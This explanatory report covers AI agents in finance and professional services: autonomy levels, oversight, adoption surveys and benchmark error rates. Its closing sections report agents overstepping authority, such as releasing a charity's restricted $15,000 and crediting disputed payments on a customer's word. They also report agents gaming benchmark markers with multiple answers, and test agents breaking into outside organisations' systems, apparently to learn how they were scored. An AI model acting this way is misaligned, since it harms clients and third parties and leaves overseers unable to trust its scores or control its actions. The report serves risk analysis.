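# How autonomous AI agents change risk and oversight in advisory and financial services

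## What is an AI agent in a financial or professional firm, and how was such work checked before?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as databases, email, payment systems or trading systems. Banks, brokers, investment advisers, insurers, auditors, law firms and consultancies have used software for decades to calculate and search, and for a few years to draft text. An agent can also take actions such as changing a client's record, sending a letter or moving money, and it can do so for hundreds of clients in the time an employee takes to deal with one. These firms developed their checks around work done by people, so agents raise questions about errors, supervision, duties to clients, liability and the stability of markets.

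Suppose a wealth manager looks after the savings of a 61-year-old client who holds 65% of her money in shares. The client calls to say that she will retire next year, four years sooner than planned, and somebody types a note of the call into her file. An agent reads the file, proposes selling some of the shares and buying bonds, writes the rationale that the firm keeps on record, and places the order. These steps are routine work for an adviser and a back office. Firms remain reluctant to hand over the last step. Most agents now in use make recommendations and leave the decision to people, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's account of a survey by two UK regulators.

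### What separates an agent from older software

A chatbot could tell the adviser how much a person close to retirement might sensibly hold in shares and draft the letter to the client. The adviser would then do the rest.

A fixed script could produce an order, but only under the conditions written into it. Suppose the firm's rebalancing script sells shares whenever they pass 70% of a portfolio. At 65%, it does nothing for this client, because the relevant fact is in a note of a phone call and the script does not use such notes. A trading algorithm starts later, when it receives an order to sell a given number of shares. It splits the order into small pieces over an afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. It acts within fractions of a second and nobody approves each trade, but it does not determine whether this client should sell at all.

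Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. A classical trading system executes a strategy that people fixed in advance, and a generative model writes a report when someone prompts it. An agentic trading system would continuously watch the market, adapt its strategy and maintain its own risk controls to pursue portfolio objectives that human managers set. Their definition is demanding because it also includes continuous learning, whereas the agent in the example need not learn anything from one client to the next.

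Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, distinguishes generations of software by how much of the workflow they cover. A financial decision involves gathering information, interpreting it, setting priorities, choosing an action and monitoring the results. A trading algorithm handles a narrow part near the end of this process, and a model that forecasts share prices handles a part in the middle. An agent may handle nearly all of it, so it can misread a client's retirement date and trade on the error without anyone reviewing it first.

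Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, and the leading developers define it differently. OpenAI stresses accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a language model directing its own process and use of tools. A system that only calls a tool and one that pursues a long-running objective may both be called agents, although they need quite different tests.

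Sheldon Mills raises the same concern about loose usage in *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance that he led for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. He notes that vendors increasingly sell older rules-based workflows as "agentic". He reserves the word for systems that decide for themselves how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. The rebalancing script does not meet that definition, even if its vendor calls it agentic.

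### Five roles for the person

An autonomy level is how much an agent may do before a person must decide. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. Car makers and regulators now use a similar scale for driving automation. Mills takes his version from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

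Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this by keeping the model, tools and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI) the same and changing only the user's role. A strong model may have to ask before every step, while a weak one may do simple sums unattended. Someone at the firm or its supplier therefore still has to choose how much freedom an agent gets when the firm buys a more capable model. The five roles look like this for the client who retires early.

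| Adviser's role | What the agent does | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises the file and drafts passages on request | Works out the change, finishes the rationale, enters the order |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on agreed parts, such as comparing bond funds | Edits the plan, does the other parts, enters the order |
| Consultant | Leads the analysis, asks about the client's needs, recommends a change | Answers the questions and decides whether to go ahead |
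| Approver | Prepares the proposal, the rationale and a completed order, then waits | Approves or rejects the order |
| Observer | Reviews the file whenever something changes and places orders within limits | Sets the limits, watches the results, steps in if needed |

The consultant and approver roles are the hardest to tell apart. In the version by Feng and colleagues, an agent asks open questions when the adviser is a consultant, such as what the client will live on between retirement and her state pension. When the adviser is an approver, the agent has already made its choice and asks for a yes or a no, for example on a finished order to sell a fifth of the client's shares.

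Mills gives two descriptions of the consultant that do not quite match. In one, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. In the other, which the table follows, the AI recommends and the human decides. An adviser who only gives guidance may never make the decision to sell, so a firm that uses the term needs to say which meaning it intends.

Feng and colleagues give their observer only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, while Mills's observer sets boundaries beforehand and intervenes when the system crosses them. Mills's arrangement is closer to how a financial firm would run such a system. He expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

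Two older terms also apply to the five roles. A *human in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches results and can step in, but does not approve each action. The operator, the collaborator and the consultant who decides are in the loop, while the observer is on it. The approver can be either, depending on which actions need a signature. For example, an adviser who approves every order is in the loop for orders, but may be only on the loop for the reading and reasoning that produced them.

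Being on the loop is most useful when a person can undo a mistake. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes a middle grade of autonomy at which people can correct, override or compensate for automatic decisions afterwards. A person can fix a wrong address in a client's file by correcting it. But once a mistaken share sale has gone through, the firm can only compensate the client by buying the shares back at the current price and bearing the difference.

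### The kinds of work in question

The running example is investment advice and portfolio management, but agents also read, judge, write and act in other parts of finance. In lending, an agent can collect an applicant's bank statements, recommend a decision and release the loan. In insurance, it can sort claims and pay the simple ones. A payments agent moves balances between accounts and settles bills, and a trading agent both chooses positions and executes the trades.

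In audit, tax, law and consulting, by contrast, the product is usually a document that someone else relies on, and the act is signing, filing or sending it. An audit agent might match invoices against ledger entries and record that a balance is correct. A tax agent might complete and submit a return, a legal agent might mark up a contract and return it to the other side, and a consulting agent might assemble the figures behind a recommendation to close a factory. No money moves when the error is made, so it may surface much later, in a dispute or a failed business.

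The five roles apply to this second group only by analogy. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) warns that even wholesale financial firms, which deal with institutions rather than consumers, should not assume the findings apply to them. The roles are general enough to describe a lawyer's work on a contract, but Mills's judgements about which tasks firms will delegate rest on evidence from retail finance.

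Lending also shows how autonomy differs from automation. Many lenders already use software to assess loan applications automatically. If such a lender replaces its old scoring formula with an AI model, the human role does not change, so Mills counts this as little change in autonomy. Autonomy increases where a person used to exercise judgement and no longer does.

### How firms checked the work of people

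Before agents, several people would have handled the client's change of plan. A junior colleague would prepare the proposal and an adviser would approve it, so that no one person both originated and released a transaction. A licensed supervisor would then review the adviser's work, reading some files in full and others only when something looked odd. In a law or audit firm, a partner would do this review.

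Risk and compliance staff, who work further from the client, monitor the business as a whole. They look at reports of unusual trades, complaints and breached limits, and they can question an adviser whose clients all seem to buy the same fund. Months later, auditors draw a sample of files and test whether the earlier checks took place and whether the recorded reasons support the trades. Banks call this arrangement the *three lines of defence*, in which the business checks itself, risk and compliance check the business, and internal audit checks both.

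Each of these checks depends on work arriving slowly enough for people to read it. An approver's signature is meaningful only if the approver had time to read the file. A supervisor can rely on a sample because an adviser produces a limited number of files between reviews, so the supervisor can catch a bad habit while the damage is still small. Auditors can check the work much later for the same reason.

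Suppose that a proper review of one portfolio change takes twenty minutes, so a reviewer can check 21 in a seven-hour day. An agent that completes one change a minute produces 420 in the same time. The firm must then hire nineteen more reviewers, review only one change in twenty, or find another kind of check. Working slowly also gave people a chance to catch errors informally. A junior who spends an hour on a file has time to wonder whether the retirement date is a typing error and to ask a colleague.

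Trading algorithms broke the assumption about pace long ago. Firms partly solved the problem by testing each algorithm before use and setting hard limits, which are restrictions enforced by separate software, such as a cap on the value of an order. Hard limits work for agents too, because a cap works the same way whatever produced the order. Testing beforehand works less well for agents because, unlike an algorithm with fixed rules, an agent chooses its steps afresh for each file and can meet a phone note unlike any in the test set.

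The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that at three roundtables in late 2025, several participants told regulators that their usual way of validating models, which rests on understanding how inputs map to outputs, would not be sustainable in its current form as agentic systems spread. They suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a June 2026 speech quoted in the essay *Agents of Change, Indeed*, saying that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". That is a forecast, and firms could still prove it wrong for large or irreversible actions. Mills expects retail firms to automate more where work is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or matters greatly to a customer.

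### Risk, control and accountability

Arguments about fast agents often run together three matters that speed can affect separately. *Total risk* is the harm a firm should expect from all its decisions taken together. In the simplest form it is a product:

expected loss = number of decisions × share that are wrong × average cost of a wrong one

A firm that makes 1,000 portfolio changes a year and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20 mistakes. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would cut this to 5, but if the firm used the agent's speed to make 50,000 changes a year, there would be 250 mistakes. These numbers are illustrative, and the larger volume may bring benefits that offset the mistakes. If people did all the work, for example, a client might stay heavily invested in shares until her next annual review. The calculation also counts 250 scattered errors the same as one error repeated 250 times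 in a morning, though a firm would find the second far harder to absorb.

*Control* is the ability to notice a wrong action and stop or reverse it in time. Control can be poor even when total risk is low, for example, when an accurate agent trades all weekend while nobody watches.

*Accountability* concerns who must answer for an action and put it right. The FCA reminded firms in November 2026 that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. A manager may therefore have to answer for orders she had no time to read. Mills adds that responsibility becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on outside suppliers.

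If the agent misreads the retirement date and sells too much, the client will complain to her wealth manager. Accountability determines what she can expect from that complaint. Control concerns whether anyone at the firm could have caught the sale that afternoon. Total risk includes how many other clients' dates the agent misread in the same week and what those sales cost them.

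## How much are firms and customers letting agents do?

Most UK financial firms that answered a regulators' survey in 2026 use AI agents, but few let them trade, make payments or make decisions for customers. The Bank of England and the FCA published the results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), their fourth survey on the subject. The 196 respondents included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

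Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site, also gives the share of firms with agents at each of four autonomy levels. For each level, the table adds the nearest of Mills's five roles and a rough number of firms, which assumes that all 105 answered the question.

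| What the agent does | Share of firms | Firms out of 105 | Nearest role for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a person's decision | 80% | 84 | Operator, collaborator or consultant |
| Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | No exact match |
| Acts with conditional autonomy, so that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% | 23 | Approver, for those actions |
| Starts and executes actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 | Observer |

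The shares add up to 150% because one firm can run several agents at different levels. The last row represents about two firms, and one more would have raised the figure to 3%. The figure is good evidence that broad autonomy is rare, but it is based on too few firms to measure growth.

Press coverage focused on the 2%, though the 46% may matter more. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules changes records or sends things, and DIGIT's description of this level doesn't mention a person's approval. If the wealth manager let its agent sell up to 5% of any client's portfolio without asking, the agent would decide by itself whether to sell a retiring client's shares, and the firm could still report it as one that follows rules. Another firm might put its old rebalancing script in the same category, although Mills would not call that script an agent. The 46% probably includes both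 kinds of system.

Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and writing software. Only 16% use them to send automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% use agents, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. At a typical firm in the survey, an agent might summarise the retiring client's file, but a person would still place the order.

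### Why the 2024 figures are a poor baseline

The share of surveyed firms using any kind of AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a briefing for lawyers, warns that the respondents and the scope of the regulators' questions changed after 2024, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. Those changes may explain part of the rise.

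The figures for autonomy are even harder to compare. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reported that about 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. In 2026 the regulators counted firms instead and again got 2%, but the match is a coincidence, and the two numbers don't show whether autonomy rose or fell. A bank with one fully autonomous system among fifty would have added one use case in fifty to the 2024 figure, but in 2026 it would count as a whole firm with broad autonomy.

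The survey was also voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), and firms with AI projects have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire than firms without any. If none of the 91 firms that did not complete the full survey had agents, the share of all 196 respondents with agents would be 43%. It could not exceed 86%, the share that use AI at all. The figure for the whole sector could fall outside this range.

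A count of firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems that firms reported and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business, according to Lewis Silkin. AI use at those ten firms probably affects more customers than AI use at the other 186.

### Other surveys, other numbers

In surveys elsewhere, the share of financial firms with agents ranges from 30% to 62%. The best-known survey is by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, which surveyed firms, AI vendors and regulators around the world. It found that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

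The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) counts anything "at pilot stage or beyond" in its figures for individual tasks, so a firm trying out a tool in one department counts the same as a firm that depends on it. If the 52% "using" agents was counted the same way, the share with agents in regular use is lower. Burges Salmon's account of the findings describes a significant gap between firms at an early experimental stage and firms that have integrated AI across the institution.

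The answers also depend on how firms rate themselves. Of the industry respondents, 53% spend less than $100,000 a year on AI and still report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. They could do this by buying finished products from suppliers, which the centre suggests is one reason for the quick uptake, but such low spending is hard to reconcile with building agents into a firm's core systems. The centre reports that firms in emerging markets describe higher levels of deployment than firms in advanced economies, while Burges Salmon's account of the same survey places the most mature users in advanced economies.

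Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30% of institutions were using agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Use and testing together come to 55%, close to the Cambridge figure. The survey covered 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. The 30% is probably six institutions, because all the percentages in the report are multiples of five, as they would be if the regulator counted each of the 20 groups once.

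The highest of these figures comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. In June 2026 it reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That means about 58% of firms give agents some autonomy. If autonomy includes acting within set rules, the comparable figure in the UK survey is at least 46% rather than 2%, and differences between the samples could explain the remaining gap.

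A survey outside finance found more autonomy. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 41% of whom said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. EY sells advice on adopting and controlling AI, so it benefits if clients believe that others are adopting AI quickly and need better controls. Its respondents may also want to appear advanced. A bank answering its own regulator has a reason to understate its agents' autonomy, because the regulator may question it. The size of these effects is unknown, but they would widen the gap between the two surveys' results.

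### Where named firms draw the line

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report of 13 November 2026 summarised by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These are two of the largest banks in the United States and two of its best-known hedge fund managers, so they have the money and the engineers. The restriction presumably applies to choosing what to buy and sell, not to the algorithms that execute orders, and an agent could still prepare research for a trader.

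Breeden described a similar division in her June speech. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly. Such tasks might include matching the two sides of a completed trade or chasing a missing document. Errors in these tasks can cost money, but firms usually have time to correct them before settlement, when the shares and cash change hands.

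Some of the restraint comes from firms' own risk departments. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said these departments were still cautious about AI, which could delay deployment, but disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. It stemmed partly from a shortage of people who understand the technology and partly from a wish to show that the firm had met every regulatory expectation. If skills are the main obstacle, autonomy could rise quickly once firms hire or train the right staff, even if the agents became no more capable.

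The financial surveys don't cover auditors, law firms or consultancies. EY's figures are a partial substitute because they include acts that matter in professional work. Among EY's respondents, 19% let agents sign and execute contracts and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. But these respondents are more often clients of professional firms than the firms themselves. A manufacturer that lets an agent sign a routine supply contract takes on a commercial risk of its own, while a law firm that lets an agent send advice puts its client at risk. The 19% therefore doesn't indicate how many law firms would let agents send advice.

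### What customers would hand over

In an April 2026 survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers with an everyday bank account, 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals (FCA, 2026). The consultancy Yonder ran the survey for the Mills Review and described a range of plausible near-term uses of AI to respondents. The Mills Review finds demand strongest where choices feel complex or the stakes are high, as in debt advice, pensions and investments.

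Banks and brokers are starting with internal tasks and holding back on anything that commits a customer's money, while customers interested in using agents most want help with the decisions that are hardest to undo. One explanation is that few of these customers have an adviser. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so a person who would give an agent control of her pension may be comparing the agent with no help at all.

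Consumers are less willing when the question is more specific. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* reports that only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. An agent that moves savings between accounts every week could hardly work without that access. At least a third of the people who like the idea of an autonomous agent would therefore refuse it the data it needs, unless they had a simpler kind of agent in mind. Many people are not interested at all. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, 45% of consumers think AI would bring them no advantage in managing everyday money, and 24% could think of nothing that would persuade them to try it.

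Most respondents have never tried the products they were asked about. Yonder used an online panel, with quotas for age, region, internet ability and other characteristics (FCA, 2026). The quotas correct for some of the differences between panel members and other people, but not for any difference between what respondents say and what they would do if a real app asked for permission to move their savings. In a separate EY survey, a lower share, 14%, were comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI, according to City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss*. The word "fully" may account for much of the difference, since in Yonder's version the customer set the goals first.

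AI use is already common, but mainly for seeking help. Among consumers who shopped for pensions or investments in the previous twelve months, 29% used AI. The FCA also says that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used it to help with investing (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). The two figures need not conflict, because the second group is younger and its figure covers any use at all. Both would include someone who asked a chatbot to explain what a bond is and then made every decision herself. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on advice from such a tool and lose money.

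Personal agents, which deal with firms on a customer's behalf, are at an earlier stage. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected the first consumer applications to reach the market "in earnest" early in 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). In October 2026 she told a parliamentary committee that applications to the FCA's testing programmes had risen by roughly half in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents. Pilots show that firms expect demand, but they are little evidence of how many customers will delegate payments once the novelty has gone.

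### What the surveys cannot measure

These percentages don't measure how many actions agents take. An insurer whose agent corrects ten addresses a week counts the same toward the 46% as one whose agent settles 4,000 claims a week. The expected loss from errors depends on the number of decisions, so two firms that give identical answers can carry very different risks. The number of decisions can also grow a hundredfold at a firm that already has agents without changing the adoption figure.

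It is equally hard to tell how much money agents handle. An agent that pays £40 travel claims and one that releases £400,000 business loans may both act within predefined rules. The UK regulators came closest to measuring this when they asked firms which systems were highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53% of those systems, up from 35% in 2024. But each firm judges materiality for itself, and the answers don't include amounts in pounds.

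The surveys record whether firms have controls for checking AI. In the UK, 94% of full respondents had firm-wide policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms.

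A firm that reports human approval may have a reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each file or one who clicks through sixty in an hour. EY's survey also lacks this kind of detail. Just over half of the organisations it surveyed monitor most or all of their agents in real time, and 99% had an agent problem or near miss (a wrong action blocked in time) in the past year, but EY did not measure how serious these were. Better evidence would have to come from firms' own logs, which can record how many actions each agent took, what they were worth, how many a reviewer rejected and how long the reviewer spent on each.

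## How often do agents get financial and professional work wrong?

The best AI agents still get a large share of realistic financial and professional tasks wrong. Firms seldom publish error rates from their own logs, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that experts have solved. Scores rose quickly during 2026, but the top scores range from 27% to 88%, depending on the type of work and how testers define success.

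### What the tests ask for

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on month-end bookkeeping. Accountants invented ten companies, each with files as they stood at the end of a month, and planted contradictions in those files. An agent receives a short request, such as reconciling two ledgers, and has to find the seven or eight relevant files itself. Another AI model marks the answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and its marks matched those of human experts 97% of the time. The headline score is the average share of criteria met.

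*The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a best score on Mercor's accounting test of 56.4% in July 2026 and 71.5% in late November. Mercor, which built the test with the finance software company Ramp, cut it from 160 tasks to 100 between those dates, so better models don't explain the whole rise. The tasks are probably harder than an ordinary month's bookkeeping, because the designers selected material on which three leading models had done badly. Mercor sells expert-written training tasks to AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that models need more training.

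Mercor's older benchmark covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. When *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in January, the best agent passed 24.0% of tasks. By 22 November the best score was 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Part of this rise comes from changes to the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September revision raised scores by rewriting tasks so that each had one clear answer and adding missing information to the files.

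The 84.2% is probably a pass rate, the share of tasks passed in full at the first attempt. It could instead be the average share of criteria met, which Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* names as the main measure. But Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists one model at 68.6%, exactly the figure that Bennett and colleagues give for tasks passed in full at the first attempt. A separate run, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, has a best pass rate of 59.1%. Different models lead that table, which may explain much of the gap.

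*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer service at an imaginary bank, using 698 documents that describe the bank's products and rules. An AI model plays the customer, who might want to dispute a payment or replace a card. The testers check whether the bank's records end up correct, not how pleasant the conversation was. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it instead.

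The best agent completed 25.5% of these tasks in March. Even when the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was below 40%, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. By late November, Mercor's best result on the current version was 59.8%, and the best result on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions about company filings, set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. An answer scores zero if it gets an essential fact wrong and loses some marks for smaller omissions. On 9 June the best agent scored 57.9%, and none answered more than 46% of questions perfectly. The leading agents scored above 70% on summarising earnings, but no more than 23% on building financial models or compiling the prices paid in past takeovers. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*,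 a software vendor's guide, gives a best score of 60.6% at the end of August.

OpenAI's GDPval covers office work in 44 occupations, but only five of its 220 public tasks are for accountants and auditors. In OpenAI's original method, professionals compared an agent's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best score in Mercor's own run of the test is 88.3%, which does not mean that agents matched professionals 88% of the time. On an extended version with newly written tasks, the best score falls to 76.4%. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have trained on material similar to the public ones.

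| Benchmark | Work tested | What earns the score | Best score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work in 44 occupations | Mercor's own marking | 88.3% | 22 November |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, law | Probably tasks passed in full at the first attempt | 84.2% | 22 November |
| APEX-Accounting | Month-end bookkeeping | Average share of criteria met | 71.5% | 25 November |
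| Finance Agent v2 | Questions on company filings | Partial credit, or zero if an essential fact is wrong | 60.6% | 30 August |
| τ³-Banking | Bank customer service | Correct final state of the bank's records | 59.8% (Mercor), 51.3% (Artificial Analysis) | 22 November, 1 December |
| Harvey LAB | Legal memos and contract mark-ups | Quality of the finished document | 27.4% | 22 November |

The Harvey LAB benchmark has 1,749 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score on it, 27.4%, and also the highest score on the legal part of the APEX-Agents benchmark, 76.7%. Neither figure is a general success rate for AI in law, because each reflects one set of tasks and one way of marking them.

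### Why an average score misleads a supervisor

On a bookkeeping task with fifteen criteria, an agent that meets 71.5% of them misses about four. The supervisor does not know which four, and the answer may look complete. Benchek and colleagues describe an agent checking how a law firm had recorded costs paid on behalf of clients. It found that two balances agreed, corrected a labelling mistake worth $2,950 and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account, the error the task was built around, but still met 11 of the 24 criteria.

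Agents can also fail a task that they have completed before. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* separate attempts. The more familiar pass@k counts the tasks it completes at least once in *k* attempts. Pass^k matters even to a firm that handles each client's file only once. A wealth manager might try an agent on one early retirement case, see a good result and let it process the next three hundred. The trial shows that the agent can do the task, which is closer to what pass@k measures, but not that it will do it consistently.

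In the July accounting results, the best pass@8 was 21.5% (about 34 of 160 tasks) and the best pass^8 was 2.6% (about 4 tasks). The newer models that score 71.5% on criteria may be more consistent, but Mercor says even the best of them fully complete only a small share of tasks at the first attempt. In banking, consulting and law, Bennett and colleagues report a best pass^4 of 56.3% in September, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some agents made sense of a confusing email thread in one run and did not look for it in the next.

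Repeated attempts can also help a firm decide what to delegate. In the March bank tests, the agent that did best over four attempts completed about 25% of tasks at a single attempt. If it had had the same 25% chance on every task, it would have completed a given task four times in a row with a probability of

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.4%

The actual pass^4, the rate at which the agent succeeds on all four attempts at a task, was 13.4%. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others, and a bank that knew which tasks it did reliably could delegate those.

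METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds a similar gap when it sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In August 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person two and a quarter hours, but could complete 80% only when the tasks took about 25 minutes. Newer models manage much longer tasks. METR tests mostly software work, so these times do not apply directly to audits or loan files. But a firm that reads that an agent can handle two-hour jobs may be reading about a 50% success rate, and even an 80% success rate leaves one task in five undone or wrong.

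The budget for each task also affects reliability. Claude Fable 5, which led the accounting test in July, scored 11.8% when Benchek and colleagues let it spend $1 per task and 55.2% when they allowed $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% at $1 and gained less than five points from the larger budget. A firm that tests an agent with a large budget and then caps its spending could get much worse results than it saw in testing.

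Test scores can overstate how accurate an agent is. In July, Mercor found that some agents were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, because the marker gave credit if any of them was right. Some older models scored more than 20 points lower under a stricter marker. If an analyst at a bank submits two valuations, whoever reads them has to choose between them, and an agent that acts on its own valuation has to choose one itself.

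Markers can also be too harsh, and some of the failures in these scores are disagreements about the question. In one example published by Vals AI, an agent was asked whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to its policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no. The agent replied that Centene owed nothing when judged as a single company-wide plan but that some of its local plans did pay, and it cited $87.5 million of rebates in Missouri. It lost marks, though a specialist might defend the answer.

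### Five kinds of failure

When agents fail, they have usually found the right documents but applied them wrongly. Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 failures by the three best accounting agents. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly seven in ten of them to flawed reasoning, and none came from misusing a tool. The sample is small and an AI model did the sorting, but the pattern was similar for all three agents. This suggests that a reviewer who only confirms that the cited documents exist would miss most of these errors.

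Invented facts and sources are the exception, since anyone can detect them by looking them up. The best-known case in consulting is a report on Australia's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations, which Deloitte wrote for the country's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. Soon after the department published it in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The firm maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

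The AI in this case helped draft a document, and people at Deloitte then delivered it. Invented sources can therefore pass review at a large professional firm, but we cannot tell from this case how often an agent that files documents by itself would invent them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court cases in which a party relied on material that an AI model had made up. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he had catalogued at least 490 filings, and the total has grown since. Many came from people without a lawyer, though courts have also sanctioned professionals. The database includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a court mentioned, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so the count cannot be turned into an error rate. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey LAB, a document that contains a material fabrication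 gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

Wrong arithmetic or data is harder to spot. In one accounting task, the agent had to divide by a fixed number of hotel room-nights but first subtracted the out-of-order rooms, which makes any figure per room-night too high. The division was correct, so a reviewer who repeated it would get the same wrong result. In another task, two models from different developers posted the same incorrect cost figure because both took it from the same source.

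Agents often misread instructions because the request is vague. In the bank test, a customer asks which account offers the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume she means credit cards, although other accounts have referral bonuses too. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to such assumptions and to inefficient searching. A human clerk would probably ask her what she meant. The accounting test cannot measure whether agents ask for clarification, because its designers left out every task that requires asking a person a question.

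Some agents also ignore instructions available to them. Bennett and colleagues told agents that a firm's preferences might be in its emails and other files, yet GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the communications in only about 15% of runs. They scored significantly higher on tasks where they did search.

An agent can also reason correctly from the wrong client's facts. It might work out a suitable mix of shares and bonds for someone retiring next year and apply it to a client who is retiring in ten years. None of these benchmarks reports how often this happens. It could hardly happen in the accounting test because each company's files are sealed off from the others. An agent at a real accounting firm, however, may move between hundreds of clients in a day. The closest example is a property task in which two agents found the correct floor area of one new lease but reported it as the total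 for the whole business.

Finally, agents sometimes exceed their authority. In one task, a charity held $15,000 that it could release only with the donor's written permission. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the charity's programme director as that permission and released the money. Agents in the bank test made a similar mistake when a customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputed payments. Many credited her account even though the system had just shown that a dispute was still under review. Shi and colleagues attribute only about 4% of failures to agents trusting customers' claims too much, but a fraudster could exploit that trust.

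The most serious examples of 2026 come from AI developers' own tests. In July, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in an August review that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

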